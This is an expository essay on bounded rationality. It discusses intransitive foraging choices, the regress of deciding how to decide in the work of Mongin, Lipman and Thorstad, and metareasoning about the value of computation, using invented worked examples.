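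In *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, Trimmer (2013) reached a similar result for a predator deciding which herd to attack. When its energy reserves are moderate, the best choice can be herd B if only A and B are available, but herd A if a third herd is available too. To predict its choice, an observer would have to know how hungry the predator was and which herds it could see.

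A good procedure can produce acts the agent would rank lower even when luck and hunger play no part. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, model an animal that maximises its rate of food gain when an item available now may soon disappear and a better one may soon return. The animal can also infer something about what it will find next from which foods are present. *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (Nature News, 2014) reports that, for some food values and some chances of appearing and vanishing, the best policy is to take B over A, C over B, and A over C.

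A simpler invented case shows how this can happen. A bird has ten minutes left before dark, and it gets nothing from an item that it doesn't finish. There are three kinds of food:

- **A**, a fly, gives 4 units of food and takes 2 minutes to eat.
- **B**, a beetle, gives 6 units and takes 6 minutes.
- **C**, a fruit, gives 8 units and takes 8 minutes.

The insects escape as soon as the bird starts on something else, but the fruit stays where it is. The bird's best policy is then as follows:

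| On offer | Best policy | Food gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fly and beetle | Beetle | 6 |
| Beetle and fruit | Fruit | 8 |
| Fly and fruit | Fly, then fruit | 12 |
| All three | Fly, then fruit | 12 |

The bird takes the beetle over the fly, the fruit over the beetle, and the fly over the fruit, so its choices form a cycle. It also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it prefers the beetle to the fly until the fruit appears. It then takes the fly, because it has time for the fruit after a fly but not after a beetle.

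The example depends on the insects escaping. If they stayed, as the fruit does, the bird could eat the fly and the fruit in either order, and nothing would force it into a cycle. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* makes the same point about the 2014 model, in which independence fails only when some options may be unavailable later.

### Whether the options were misdescribed

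The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the 2014 results were not anomalous. In his view, the choices only seem to break the rules because there are more than three options and the modeller has left out the chances that options will appear or disappear. Huneman and Martens agree that many such supposed cases break no axiom once we redescribe them.

The reply works for the bird. Its real options are plans for the ten minutes, and it ranks them by how much food they bring: the fly followed by the fruit (12), the fruit alone (8), the beetle alone (6) and the fly alone (4). This ranking is complete and transitive, and the bird always takes the highest plan available. "The fly" is two different options, depending on whether a fruit follows. Under Gustafsson's test, we can separate two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The redescription also passes this test,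 because a bird that wants food should prefer 12 units to 4.

But an observer now needs more information to predict the bird. Someone who has seen it take the beetle over the fly and the fruit over the beetle will expect it to take the fruit over the fly, and so will someone who knows only how much food is in each. To predict correctly, they have to know how long each item takes to eat, when it gets dark, and which items will stay where they are. If the fruit has a probability p of still being there after the bird eats the fly, eating the fly first brings 4 + 8p units on average, and the bird should do so only if p is more than a half. An observer who thinks p is 0.4 will wrongly predict a bird that has good reason to think it is 0.6.

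The same reply doesn't work for the traveller. If we included the time and effort of deliberating in the description of her options, satisficing would be her best way of choosing. But the Lakeside was on her screen, and booking it would have taken no longer than rejecting it. However we describe the rooms, she passed over a better one. An observer who knew her goal and every fact about the rooms would still have predicted her choice wrongly.

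An animal can end up in the traveller's position when its surroundings change. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, suggest that some bad decisions are side effects of rules that work well where they evolved. They argue that several rules may do well in the wild, and that some of these may do very badly in a laboratory. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty similarly told Nature News that foraging animals rarely meet all their options at once, so they may have evolved to decide whether to eat an item or keep looking, and that choosing between two items side by side in an experiment is an unusual problem for them.

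Suppose an experimenter offers our bird a fly and a fruit, and takes away whichever it doesn't choose. If the bird follows the policy that served it in the wild, it will take the fly and get 4 units when it could have had 8. This choice is worse even counting future opportunities, because the experimenter removes the fruit. An observer who knows that the bird wants food and what the experimenter will do will wrongly predict that it takes the fruit. Someone who has worked out the bird's policy by watching it in the wild will correctly predict the fly, at least until the bird learns that the fruit no longer stays and changes its policy.

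## The regress of deciding how to decide

The traveller in the hotel example was right to satisfice, but working that out also took time. She could first have asked whether working it out was worth the time, but answering that question would have taken time too.

### How the problem arose

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that an act is intelligent only if it follows from intelligent planning. Planning can itself be done well or badly, so if the view were right, good planning would have to follow from earlier good planning, and so on. In a passage that Mongin quotes, Ryle concludes that "the regress is infinite, and this reduces to absurdity the theory".

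The statistician Leonard Savage met the same difficulty while developing the theory of expected utility. Conlisk reports that in 1954 Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide whether to perform, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes a 1967 remark in which Savage imagines someone betting on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π, so the bettor has to compute it even if this costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

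Suppose, with invented figures, that the bet pays $10 for naming the right digit and that computing the digit costs $20. A guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, so it is worth $1, while computing the digit loses $10. The bettor should guess. But she may not know what the computation will cost. Computing would be better than guessing if it cost less than $9, so she may want to estimate the cost before she rules it out, and making that estimate also takes work.

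In a similar example from Lipman, an agent can take $100 or choose an option that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number and knows what a prime is, but it doesn't know which option pays more. It could try a calculator, buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, but it may not be sure that any of these would work. Lipman asks why we should assume that the agent can find the best procedure if the best act is too hard for it to find.

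Economists had mostly made that assumption or avoided the question. In 1964 William Baumol and Richard Quandt wrote of an "optimally imperfect decision", in which the agent refines its calculation until the cost of refining it further would equal the expected gain. Conlisk objects that finding this point will often be harder than solving the original problem. In 1975 the economist Sidney Winter remarked that an optimisation covering all costs, including its own, "sounds like it may involve the logical difficulties of self-reference". Mongin credits Winter, not Simon, with first raising this problem in the debate about bounded rationality.

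Mongin and the economist Bernard Walliser gave the problem a mathematical form in 1988. In 1996 Conlisk surveyed the field and found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail: theirs, Lipman's, and one by the philosopher Holly Smith. In 1984 Mongin had used the regress to argue that a rational agent need not optimise, a conclusion Simon would have accepted. By 2000 he had changed his mind and was using it to argue that optimising can be irrational.

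### Why an infinite regress need not be an objection

Mongin thinks Ryle's argument proves too much. In every theory of rational choice he knows of, whether a choice is rational depends on the deliberation behind it, so the argument would rule out satisficing as well as optimising. And a theory can lead to an infinite regress without being absurd.

One of his examples is common knowledge, which game theorists routinely assume. The rules of a game are common knowledge if each player knows them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on forever. Another is rationalisability. A strategy is rationalisable if it is a best reply to some strategy of the other player, which is itself a best reply to some strategy of the first player, and so on. For instance, one driver keeps left because the other does, and the other keeps left because the first does. This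 chain of reasons never ends, but it repeats, so we can describe all of it by saying that keeping left is the best reply to keeping left. Game theorists have restated both notions without mentioning infinity.

Mongin therefore treats a regress of decisions as a sequence and asks whether it converges. The regress is harmless if, from some level on, each higher level gives the same verdict as the one below, and vicious if the verdicts never settle. Whether a regress is harmless depends on the costs and benefits involved, so the same principle can have a harmless regress in one situation and a vicious one in another.

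He also distinguishes two ways a regress can cause problems for an optimiser. One optimal solution may keep giving way to another, or optimising itself may give way to a different method, such as satisficing, which then gives way to something else. His model covers only the first. It also includes only the effort of solving the problem, not the effort of formulating it, such as finding out what the options are.

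### The model

Let E be a finite set of states, such as the possible wages, and D a finite set of acts, such as the possible outputs. U(e, d) is the utility of act d in state e, which for a firm is its profit. A rule r₁ gives an act for every state. At level 1, the agent looks for the rule r₁* that gives the best act in each state:

U(e, r₁*(e)) = max U(e, d), taken over all the acts d in D.

This ignores what it costs to use a rule. Call that cost C₁(e, r₁). At level 2, the agent looks in each state for the rule r₁ that maximises

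U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁).

Write r₂*(e) for the rule it finds. Then r₂* is a rule for choosing rules, and using it has a cost of its own, C₂, which the calculation at level 2 leaves out. At level 3 the agent counts C₂ as well, and looks for the level-2 rule r₂ that maximises

U(e, r₂(e)(e)) − C₁(e, r₂(e)) − C₂(e, r₂).

Here r₂(e) is the rule that r₂ selects in state e, and r₂(e)(e) is the act that this rule gives. The cost of using a level-3 rule first appears at level 4, and so on. Mongin calls the problem at each level a programme, and no programme includes its own cost.

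The rule r₂*(e) may differ from r₁*, in which case the agent rejects at level 2 the rule it thought best at level 1. The agent's act may change too, since r₂*(e)(e) may differ from r₁*(e). But a change of rule need not change the act, and it matters a good deal to an observer whether it does.

### A procedure that never settles and an act that never changes

Take an invented firm that can make a large or a small output. Its daily profit, before any cost of deciding, is as follows:

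| | Low wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|
| Large output | $100 | $40 |
| Small output | $70 | $60 |

At level 1 the best rule is to make a large output at the low wage and a small one at the high wage. Now suppose that at every level a rule with two possible outputs costs $5 to use and a constant rule, which gives the same output whatever the wage, costs $1. At level 2 the firm compares the four rules after subtracting these costs:

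| Rule | Low wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|
| Always large | $99 | $39 |
| Always small | $69 | $59 |
| Large at the low wage, small at the high | $95 | $55 |
| Small at the low wage, large at the high | $65 | $35 |

The firm no longer wants the rule it chose at level 1. It prefers "always large" at the low wage and "always small" at the high wage, which saves it $4 either way. But choosing between them by wage is itself a rule for choosing rules, with two possible outputs, and it costs $5 at level 3. At the low wage, the firm does better with a level-2 rule that picks "always large" whatever the wage, for a profit of 100 − 1 − 1 = $98 instead of $94. At the high wage, it does better with one that picks "always small" whatever the wage, for $58 instead of $54. The firm has again chosen different rules at different wages, and it will reject this arrangement too at level 4.

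The firm still does the work of responding to the wage, but one level up, where that work is not included in the current programme.

At every level, however, the firm's output is large at the low wage and small at the high one. An observer who knows the profit figures and the wage can therefore predict the output without knowing how many levels the firm has considered, or even that deciding has a cost. To tell which procedure the firm is using, the observer would also need to know the level at which it stopped.

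Mongin mentions two other definitions of convergence, which he finds less plausible. One is based on the decisions at the bottom level and the other on utility. The firm's regress is harmless from the start if we look at its output, but it still fails to converge if we look at its profit, which at the low wage falls from $99 to $98 to $97 and so on. If every cost halved from one level to the next, the profit would converge to $98, but the firm would still change its procedure at every level. So whether this regress is vicious depends on whether we want to settle the firm's output, its profit or its procedure.

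In Mongin's own firm, the programmers earn the same wage as everyone else, so the wage affects the cost of deciding at every level. He says the regress would change completely in character if the wage didn't have this effect. But the regress could still fail to settle, as in the example above, where the costs are the same at both wages.

### When constant rules have different costs

Mongin gives a general argument that such regresses typically do not converge. He assumes that, other things being equal, a rule costs more the more distinct decisions it includes. If |Im r| is the number of different outputs that a rule r can give, then at every level n and in every state e,

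|Im rₙ| > |Im rₙ′| implies Cₙ(e, rₙ) > Cₙ(e, rₙ′).

Mongin claims that either r₁* is constant or the regress does not converge in any state. Suppose that r₁* is not constant. In any given state, some constant rule selects the same act as r₁*, with the same benefit and at a lower cost, so r₁* cannot be the best rule at level 2. Mongin then assumes that the agent will choose this constant rule. Because r₁* selects different acts in different states, the agent chooses different constant rules in those states. So r₂* isn't constant either, and the same argument applies at the next level.

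The first step is right, but the second doesn't follow. The constant rule that matches r₁* beats r₁*, but another constant rule may have an even lower cost, and the assumption doesn't rank constant rules by cost.

Suppose that our firm has the same profits as before, but that planning a large output takes the programmers much longer than planning a small one. At either wage, "always large" costs $35, "always small" costs $1, and a rule with two outputs costs $40. This satisfies Mongin's assumption, because both constant rules cost less than either of the others. The comparison at level 2 is now:

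| Rule | Low wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|
| Always large | $65 | $5 |
| Always small | $69 | $59 |
| Large at the low wage, small at the high | $60 | $20 |
| Small at the low wage, large at the high | $30 | $0 |

The firm chooses "always small" at both wages, so its rule for choosing rules is constant. As before, a constant rule at any higher level costs $1 and a rule with two outputs costs $5. At level 3 and the low wage, the firm earns 70 − 1 − 1 = $68 by keeping this arrangement and at most $64 by changing it. At the high wage it earns $58 by keeping it, and no alternative does better. The firm has no reason to change at any later level, so the regress settles as soon as the firm counts the cost of its rules, even though r₁* was not constant.

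Mongin's proof therefore relies on the unstated assumption that all constant rules at a given level cost the same, and it works once that assumption is added. Small differences in cost would not matter in the example either. At the low wage, a large output earns $30 more than a small one, so the firm would stick with "always large" at level 2 if the extra cost of that rule over "always small" were less than $30, but it is $34.

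This firm, like the one with the five-hour programmers, ends up ignoring the wage, so an observer who forecasts from the profit figures alone will be wrong on low-wage days. An observer who also knows the costs of the rules can predict both the procedure and the output.

### Reflective coherence

Mongin calls an application of a principle reflectively coherent if the agent reaches the same conclusion whether it applies the principle only to its circumstances or also to its own application of the principle. Someone who decides by optimising should therefore find that this was the optimal way to decide, even after accounting for the effort it took. He compares this requirement to a rule in ethics against using means that undermine one's end, as a government would if it promoted tolerance by killing the intolerant.

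Mongin's case against optimising rests on the idea that a rational choice makes good use of the available means, including the agent's own time and powers of calculation. If optimising is reflectively incoherent in some situation, the agent has a good reason to give it up there. He concludes that an optimal choice can then fail to be even weakly rational, meaning that no ordinary notion of rationality calls for it.

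The two firms make this conclusion harder to accept. The first never finds a procedure that survives the next level, but it always makes the more profitable output. At level 1 it wastes money by paying $5 for a rule when $1 would do, but its output still suits its aims, which is one ordinary notion of rationality. The second firm would make a more serious mistake if it optimised only its output. On low-wage days it would earn $60, after paying for its rule, when it could have earned $69. Optimising the procedure corrects this mistake, and the regress then stops. Neither firm both chooses a bad output and finds that further optimising doesn't help.

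A less tidy set of costs can produce such a case. Suppose that at the low wage a large output again earns $30 more than a small one, before any cost of deciding. Let the constant rule that leads to a large output cost $40 more than the one that leads to a small output at the first level, $20 less at the second, $20 more at the third, and so on, and let all other rules be more expensive. A large output is then $10 worse than a small one after the firm counts the first cost, $10 better after it counts the second, $10 worse after the third, and so on without end. The firm has no output that it can defend at every level, so Mongin's objection is a serious one here. To predict the firm's output, an observer who knew all its profits and costs would still have to find out at which level it stops thinking. However, the costs are contrived, and Mongin gives no example of a real decision that follows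 this pattern.

### Whether the regress is irrelevant

Mongin considers three replies he has heard from economists and philosophers who think optimising is always rational. One is that the regress has no bearing on whether a decision principle is good. He grants that the regress may not matter to economists who only want a model that predicts behaviour, and he suspects this is why Simon never discussed it. But asking whether optimising is rational means asking whether people have good reasons to optimise, and he does not see how reflective coherence could be irrelevant to that.

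This seems right but incomplete. A firm that learns its way of deciding wastes money has learned something relevant, but how much that matters depends on how much it loses. A government that killed the intolerant would defeat its own purpose, whereas the first firm loses $4 by keeping its original rule. Incoherence like the firm's is a reason to change the rule, but hardly a reason to stop optimising output.

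Economists who care only about prediction can't always ignore the regress either. They can ignore it for the first firm, but if they ignored it for the second, they would predict the wrong output on every low-wage day.

### Whether the regress is undecidable

Another reply is that nobody can reason through infinitely many levels. Beyond some level, people may not even be able to say what the procedures are, let alone how much time and effort they take. On this view, reflective coherence matters in principle, but we can never establish whether optimising has it.

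Mongin answers first that the levels need not be stages that a person actually goes through. Even if they were, a person could finish them in a finite time if each took little enough. If the first level takes half a minute, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, they take one minute altogether. (Mathematicians use the same kind of series to answer the ancient paradoxes that purport to prove motion impossible.)

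This answer is weak, because the problems grow at each level. With two wages and two outputs, there are 4 rules at level 1. A rule at the next level assigns one of these to each wage, so there are 4 × 4 = 16, then 256, then 65,536, then more than four billion. An agent working through the rules would take longer at each level, not half as long. It might instead notice a pattern and prove that it continues, as we can with the first two firms, but then it doesn't need to go through the levels.

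His second answer is better. Someone who agrees that optimising has to be reflectively coherent, but says nobody can tell whether it is, has not defended optimising, because their own position is as undecidable as the objection.

Mongin also answers economists who say that agents optimise up to some level n and no further. If they mean that agents do not optimise above that level, he argues, the agents may not really be optimising at all, and the theory is not a theory of optimising. If they mean that agents optimise at the higher levels without being aware of it, the economists have to assume that those levels have definite costs, and the regress returns as a problem for the theory, whether or not the agent can think about those levels.

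The weak point is the claim that an agent who stops at level n isn't optimising. If an agent can choose among acts and among rules for choosing acts, but cannot conceive of anything higher, then it has no higher-level options and can optimise over all the options it has. An economist who makes this reply needs to explain which options an agent has and why they run out where they do. In Lipman's model, the sequence of options, continued far enough, reaches a point where nothing is left to add.

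### Whether the regress affects every principle alike

The remaining reply is that every principle of decision leads to a regress, so the regress is no reason to prefer another principle to optimising. Mongin agrees that they all do, since applying a principle is always a further decision. But some of those regresses may be harmless. If they were all vicious, optimising would be as unjustified as every other principle, so the reply would do little to defend it.

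He gives an example of a principle whose regress does settle. A firm could optimise up to some level and then, at every higher level, adopt the rule it already has. If the first firm did this at level 2, it would use "always large" on low-wage days and "always small" on high-wage days and never reconsider, and its output would be the same as before. This is a form of bounded rationality, because the firm doesn't check whether a different rule would be better.

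But the firm's verdicts agree from then on only because its principle is to approve what it has already done. A firm that made a small output every day and approved of this at every level would be just as coherent, although with the first firm's costs it would lose $30 on each low-wage day. Mongin concedes that such routines may be grossly inefficient but says that this is a separate question from convergence. If so, coherence is too easy to achieve to show much on its own about how well an agent chooses, and an optimiser who fails to achieve it may still choose better than someone who succeeds.

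Mongin calls the regress an argument that optimising can be irrational, not an impossibility theorem, and says that it works if the burden of proof falls on those who defend optimising. The second firm can meet that burden because its regress settles on the best rule it has. Whether other agents can meet it depends on what their rules cost, which they may have to spend time finding out.

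## How the regress can be stopped

A van driver can plan her route each morning or take her usual one out of habit. Suppose, with invented figures, that her usual route is excellent on quiet days and poor on busy ones, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. She can't tell in advance which kind it will be, but a traffic service that is never wrong will tell her for the price of a phone call. Her daily earnings, after allowing for the time that planning takes, are as follows:

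| | Quiet day | Busy day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a route | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Go by habit | $93 | $69 | $81 |
| Ring, then plan only on busy days | $93 | $90 | $91.50 |

The last row doesn't include the price of the call. Ringing raises her average from $90 to $91.50, so it is worthwhile only if the call costs less than $1.50. In that case she should go by habit on every quiet day, but if the call costs more, she should plan every day.

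An observer who knows what she wants, every figure in the table and how busy the roads are, but not the price of the call, can't say whether she will ever go by habit. A small difference in price is enough to matter. Cutting it from $1.60 to $1.40 would raise her average earnings by only 10 cents, but it would change how she picks her route on half of all days. Her earnings are much easier to forecast, because they average between $90 and $91.50 whatever the call costs. (Her route may be easy to forecast too, if planning on a quiet day only leads her back to the usual one.)

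Now suppose that the driver doesn't know the price either, and thinks it equally likely to be $1 or $3. The average is $2, so she won't ring without finding out more. If she looked the price up, she would ring whenever it was $1 and gain 50 cents, so looking it up is worth 25 cents on average. She may not know how long that would take, and could try to find out first. But suppose that answering any question takes at least 20 cents' worth of her time. Looking up the price can then leave her at most 5 cents better off, so learning how long the lookup would take is worth at most 5 cents. That is less than the value of the time she would spend learning it, so she can stop there. Each question is worth at least 20 cents less than the one before, so the chain of questions has to end.

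This works because each question is only about the cost of answering the previous one, and because the driver already knows what a call would be worth, that the service is never wrong and that no question costs less than 20 cents. An agent that also doubts these things has more to find out, and it is less clear that its questions will ever run out.

### Including every doubt and every way to resolve it

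Lipman asked whether a model can include all of an agent's doubts about its options and also every way the agent could resolve them. In his prime-number example, the agent can't tell whether a number is prime. Lipman models this as uncertainty between two states, one where the number is prime and one where it isn't, even though one of them is logically impossible. A computation helps the agent by ruling out states.

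Let D₀ be the set of acts and S₀ the set of states that the agent thinks possible. Let u₀(d, s) be how good the agent thinks act d would be in state s. A computation gives an output for each state, such as "prime" or "not prime". A decision procedure starts with either an act or a computation. If it starts with a computation, the agent sees the output and then either acts or computes again, and so on. The procedures that use computations about S₀ form a larger set of options, D₁, which includes the original acts because the agent can always act without computing.

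The agent may have new doubts about these new options, such as whether its calculator can handle 500 digits or how long the calculation would take. Lipman adds a set of states S₁ to represent such doubts. The agent could try to resolve them, perhaps by reading the calculator's manual, and this gives a larger set of options, D₂. It may then have doubts about the manual, which require another set of states, S₂. Lipman assumes that adding options never changes what the agent thinks of the earlier ones.

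The regress stops if there is a set of options that this process leaves unchanged. If U(O) stands for the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D(U(O)) for all the options it has once we include the ways of resolving that uncertainty, then we need a set O for which

O = D(U(O)).

Lipman calls this a fixed point. Combining all the levels D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on generally does not reach it, because some procedures are left out. For example, a procedure might first ask a question about S₀, then one that needs S₁, then one that needs S₂, and so on forever. Although each step belongs to some level, the whole procedure belongs to none, because at any finite level the agent can ask only about the levels below. The procedure is therefore a new option, and the agent can have doubts about it.

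Limiting the number of steps doesn't always help. If a computation has infinitely many possible outputs, a procedure can start with it and then move to a question from level 1 after the first output, from level 2 after the second, and so on. It takes only two steps, but again no finite level contains it. The ordinary sequence of levels does reach a fixed point if the number of steps has a finite limit and each computation has finitely many possible outputs and uses finitely many of the sets of doubts. Lipman prefers not to assume all this, partly because an agent with no deadline usually has time for one more computation.

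His solution is to extend the sequence with transfinite ordinals, which continue counting beyond the whole numbers. After 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Level ω contains every option from the finite levels. Level ω + 1 adds the procedures that use questions from infinitely many of those levels. These procedures raise new doubts, and the process continues.

The regress eventually stops because a single procedure can contain only so many questions. The procedure that caused trouble at level ω went through all the finite levels one after another. But some ordinals are so large that no sequence of smaller levels (first, second, third and so on) can reach them. Suppose we could list in such a sequence every word in the agent's language and every set of doubts that any one computation uses. Then we could also list all the questions that a procedure might contain. If the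 levels run up to such an ordinal, those questions all lie below some earlier level, so the procedure is already among the agent's options there and nothing new appears at the top. A richer language may need a longer sequence, but Lipman proves that some sequence is always long enough.

The proof needs a limit on how many sets of doubts one computation can use, although the limit can be a very large infinite number. Without it, the agent could ask whether any given set of states contains the true one. With three states there are 8 such questions, and with ten there are 1,024. Cantor proved that there are always more sets of states than states, even when there are infinitely many states. Each question gives the agent another procedure, so there would always be too many procedures for the states to represent its doubts about all of them.

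### An agent that takes what it perceives as best

Once the model includes all the agent's options and doubts, Lipman assumes that the agent takes the option it perceives as best. He sees no other sensible assumption, since it would be strange for the agent to think one option best and take another. So an agent can have limited rationality and still choose the best procedure, provided that "best" means best as the agent sees it.

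The agent may see things very badly, however. Suppose that the number in the prime-number example is in fact prime, so the certain $100 is better than the risky option, which pays $200 only if the number is not prime. Three agents who all want money could each pay for a reliable test, and they differ only in what they believe:

| Believed chance that the number is prime | Believed cost of the test | Expected value of the risky option | Expected value of testing first | What the agent does |
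|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $50 | $60 | $80 | Takes the $100 |
| 40% | $50 | $120 | $110 | Takes the risky option and gets nothing |
| 40% | $30 | $120 | $130 | Tests, then takes the $100 |

An observer who knows that the number is prime and that the agents want money will predict that each takes the $100 without testing. This prediction is right only for the first agent. To predict the other two, the observer would need to know what they think about the number and the test.

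Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given, so he doesn't explain where such beliefs come from. He says his model leaves out the step from the facts of a problem to the agent's view of it, which he describes as important and difficult. Even the order of the options may matter. He imagines a player with 45,000 strategies, the first of which is worse than the second. The player will probably notice this, but might not if the better strategy were in the 20,000th row instead.

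His proof also shows that a suitable set of options exists, but not how to construct it. If an observer learns the agent's perceptions only by watching what it does, any choice is consistent with the assumption that it takes the option it perceives as best. Rubinstein made this complaint about "the agent chooses what it thinks best". Lipman accepts that the model needs further assumptions about perceptions to give results. The agent also never resolves all its uncertainty, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

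Thorstad objects that the problems in such long sequences have little to do with the ones that bounded agents face. The effort needed to solve them rises rapidly from level to level, while the benefit soon shrinks. Agents with limited time and attention don't usually work with descriptions full of facts about their own deliberation, let alone transfinitely many levels of it.

Lipman's partial answer is that the person building the model goes through the sequence, not the agent. Thorstad also accepts that an agent needn't represent every part of the problem it faces. But the model still has to give the agent an opinion of every option in the final set, including procedures that nobody would ever think of. Modelling the agent as having judged such procedures worthless could give wrong predictions, because an agent that has never thought of a procedure may adopt it as soon as somebody mentions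 it. The objection is even stronger against using the fixed point to say what a person ought to do, since a person can't be expected to find it.

*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) keeps the idea of levels but treats each level as additional information processing, so how far a player reasons depends on their ability to process information. An observer who could measure that ability would have some idea where the reasoning stops.

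### What makes it rational to stop

Philosophers have mostly asked whether the person who stops is justified. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people do stop at some finite point in daily life and asks what would make stopping rational.

Roughly, Thorstad thinks people may stop deliberating once further deliberation is no longer obviously better than one of the acts available. His example is someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Suppose she has narrowed it down to $4,000 or $5,000. She could spend the evening building a spreadsheet, or first read about how to build a good one. If neither is obviously better than saving $5,000, she can save $5,000. She doesn't have to prove that more thought would be a waste of time, which would itself take more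 thought.

However, people can be wrong about what is obvious. Someone who knows little about pensions may for that reason see no benefit in the spreadsheet. This doesn't refute Lin's answer if the question is only whether the person is justified given how things seem to them, but people can then be justified in stopping much too soon. To predict when they will stop, an observer would need to know what seems obvious to them, which may be hard to infer from their goals.

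The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that an agent should decide at some level to stop deliberating, and should do so by satisficing, which means settling for something good enough. Thorstad can't see how this helps, because an agent that acts without deliberating has no guarantee of doing satisfactorily. Satisficing also doesn't remove the need for higher-level decisions, since the agent still has to choose its standards, when to change them, and the order in which it looks at the options. The traveller looking for a hotel, for example, could spend a long time deciding whether to insist on three stars or four.

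*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the difficulty of knowing when one has thought enough to act "Hamlet's problem". It proposes either accepting that the highest level of reasoning will not be optimal or questioning whether "optimal" means anything when the analysis can always be extended. The word does mean something in the van driver's case, because the value of her questions shrinks until none is worth asking. But if an agent has no idea what further thought would require or reveal, there may be no optimal stopping point.

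Thorstad's own solution is to treat the levels as separate problems, as he did with the hotel booking. A person faces one problem about what to do, another about how to decide, and perhaps another about how to choose a way of deciding. Each has its own best answer, so the person doesn't have to solve them all at once. And people face a problem at a given level only if they can choose among options there as rational agents. On many views they can do this only at the first few levels, because higher up they either can't respond to reasons or do so too automatically for their responses to count as choices.

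This explains why agents would optimise up to some level and no further. They can't optimise at levels where they are unable to choose. Even if a person could deliberate at the twelfth level, Thorstad thinks the best option there might be to do nothing, since deliberating would take too much effort and be too unreliable. Choosing well at the second level also doesn't require complicated thought. He cites work suggesting that people largely control their reasoning by responding to feelings, such as the feeling that an answer is right or that something has gone wrong, and that some other animals may do this too.

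So on this view, stopping is rational when no other option at that level has a higher expected utility. This standard can be used to judge the decision, but it isn't a method for making it. The person saving for retirement may meet the standard by luck, or miss it after doing everything she could. Her limited time is also shared between the levels, so an hour spent choosing a method leaves one less hour for using it. Thorstad can count that hour against the higher-level option, but the best answers at different levels may then require different acts, and she can perform only one.

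The firm whose output could never be defended at every level is an extreme case. Thorstad can say which choice is best at each level the firm actually faces and ignore the rest. This removes the infinite regress without making the firm much easier to predict.

### The value of a computation

A computer program that plays chess or plans a robot's movements also has to decide when to stop calculating. Computer scientists call reasoning about what to calculate metareasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed one approach, in which the program chooses computations the same way it chooses acts. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes this as selecting computations by their expected utility.

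The net value of a computation c is then

E[the expected utility of the best act after seeing the result of c] − [the expected utility of the best act now] − [the utility lost by running c].

E is the average over the results the agent thinks possible. For the driver's phone call, this is $91.50 − $90 = $1.50, minus the price of the call. For an agent that thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the number is prime, the test is worth $160 − $120 = $40 before its cost. That is why the second agent refused to pay $50 and the third was willing to pay $30. A computation is worth nothing if it couldn't change what the agent does.

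Ordinary shopping follows something like this pattern. In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) describes David buying chickpeas, milk and eggs. David takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is leaking or badly dented. He checks the date on the milk, because bottles next to each other in the shop sometimes have dates ten days apart. He opens the egg carton to check for cracks, but he doesn't turn it over to look underneath, because the one time he tried that, the eggs fell on the floor.

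Weatherson defends such shortcuts, and Thorstad defends satisficing, because they reduce the effort of deciding. Some of David's friends check the eggs more thoroughly than he does and some less. They presumably all want unbroken eggs, so an observer can't tell from this goal alone how thoroughly each will check, but could find out by going shopping with them a few times.

An agent has to estimate the value of a computation before carrying it out, and making that estimate also takes computation. One shortcut is to value each computation as if the agent were going to act immediately afterwards. This avoids considering long sequences of computations, but it can miss computations that are useful only together.

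Suppose an agent can take $100, or a bet that pays $160 if two face-down cards are the same colour and nothing otherwise. Each card is equally likely to be red or black, whatever the other is. The bet is worth $80 on average, so the agent will take the $100 if it doesn't look at the cards. It can look at either card for $10. Seeing one card leaves the chance of a match at a half, so a single look is worth nothing. Seeing both lets the agent take the bet when they match and the $100 when they don't, for an average of $130, or $110 after paying for both looks. An agent that uses the shortcut never looks at a card and ends up with $100. An observer who knows only the agent's goal and the prices will wrongly predict that it looks at both cards, while one who knows the shortcut will predict correctly every time.

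### How hard it is to choose computations optimally

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects that metareasoning brings back the regress, because weighing each policy against the resources needed to choose it also uses resources. It adds, much as Conlisk did, that the new problem is typically harder than the original one.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) examines this difficulty for an agent that is trying to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost when its actions may not turn out as planned, such as a robot crossing a building where some doors may be locked. In theory the metareasoning looks manageable because it is P-complete. This means that a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, though it is among the hardest problems of that kind.

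According to the paper, optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably more work than solving the original problem, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which starts the regress again. The agent would also need to know in advance how its planning algorithm will behave, or else learn this by running the algorithm in simulation, which adds more work.

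*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three common kinds of metareasoning are computationally hard:

- dividing time between several problems, each with an algorithm whose answer improves the longer it runs;
- deciding which of several possible acts to investigate before choosing one;
- choosing a limited number of tests to find out what situation the agent is in.

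A mining company with a small survey budget faces the second of these when it has to pick one site to dig. What it should survey next depends on what it has found so far, so it can't rank the sites at the start and work down the list.

Such results apply to finding the best answer in every case, and a rough method may do well in most cases. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* itself also develops approximations. But the difficulty of finding the best answer makes it harder to predict an agent from its goal. If an agent chose its computations optimally, an observer without access to its program would have to solve the same hard problem to forecast them. If it uses an approximation, the observer has to know which one.

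### Choosing the program in advance

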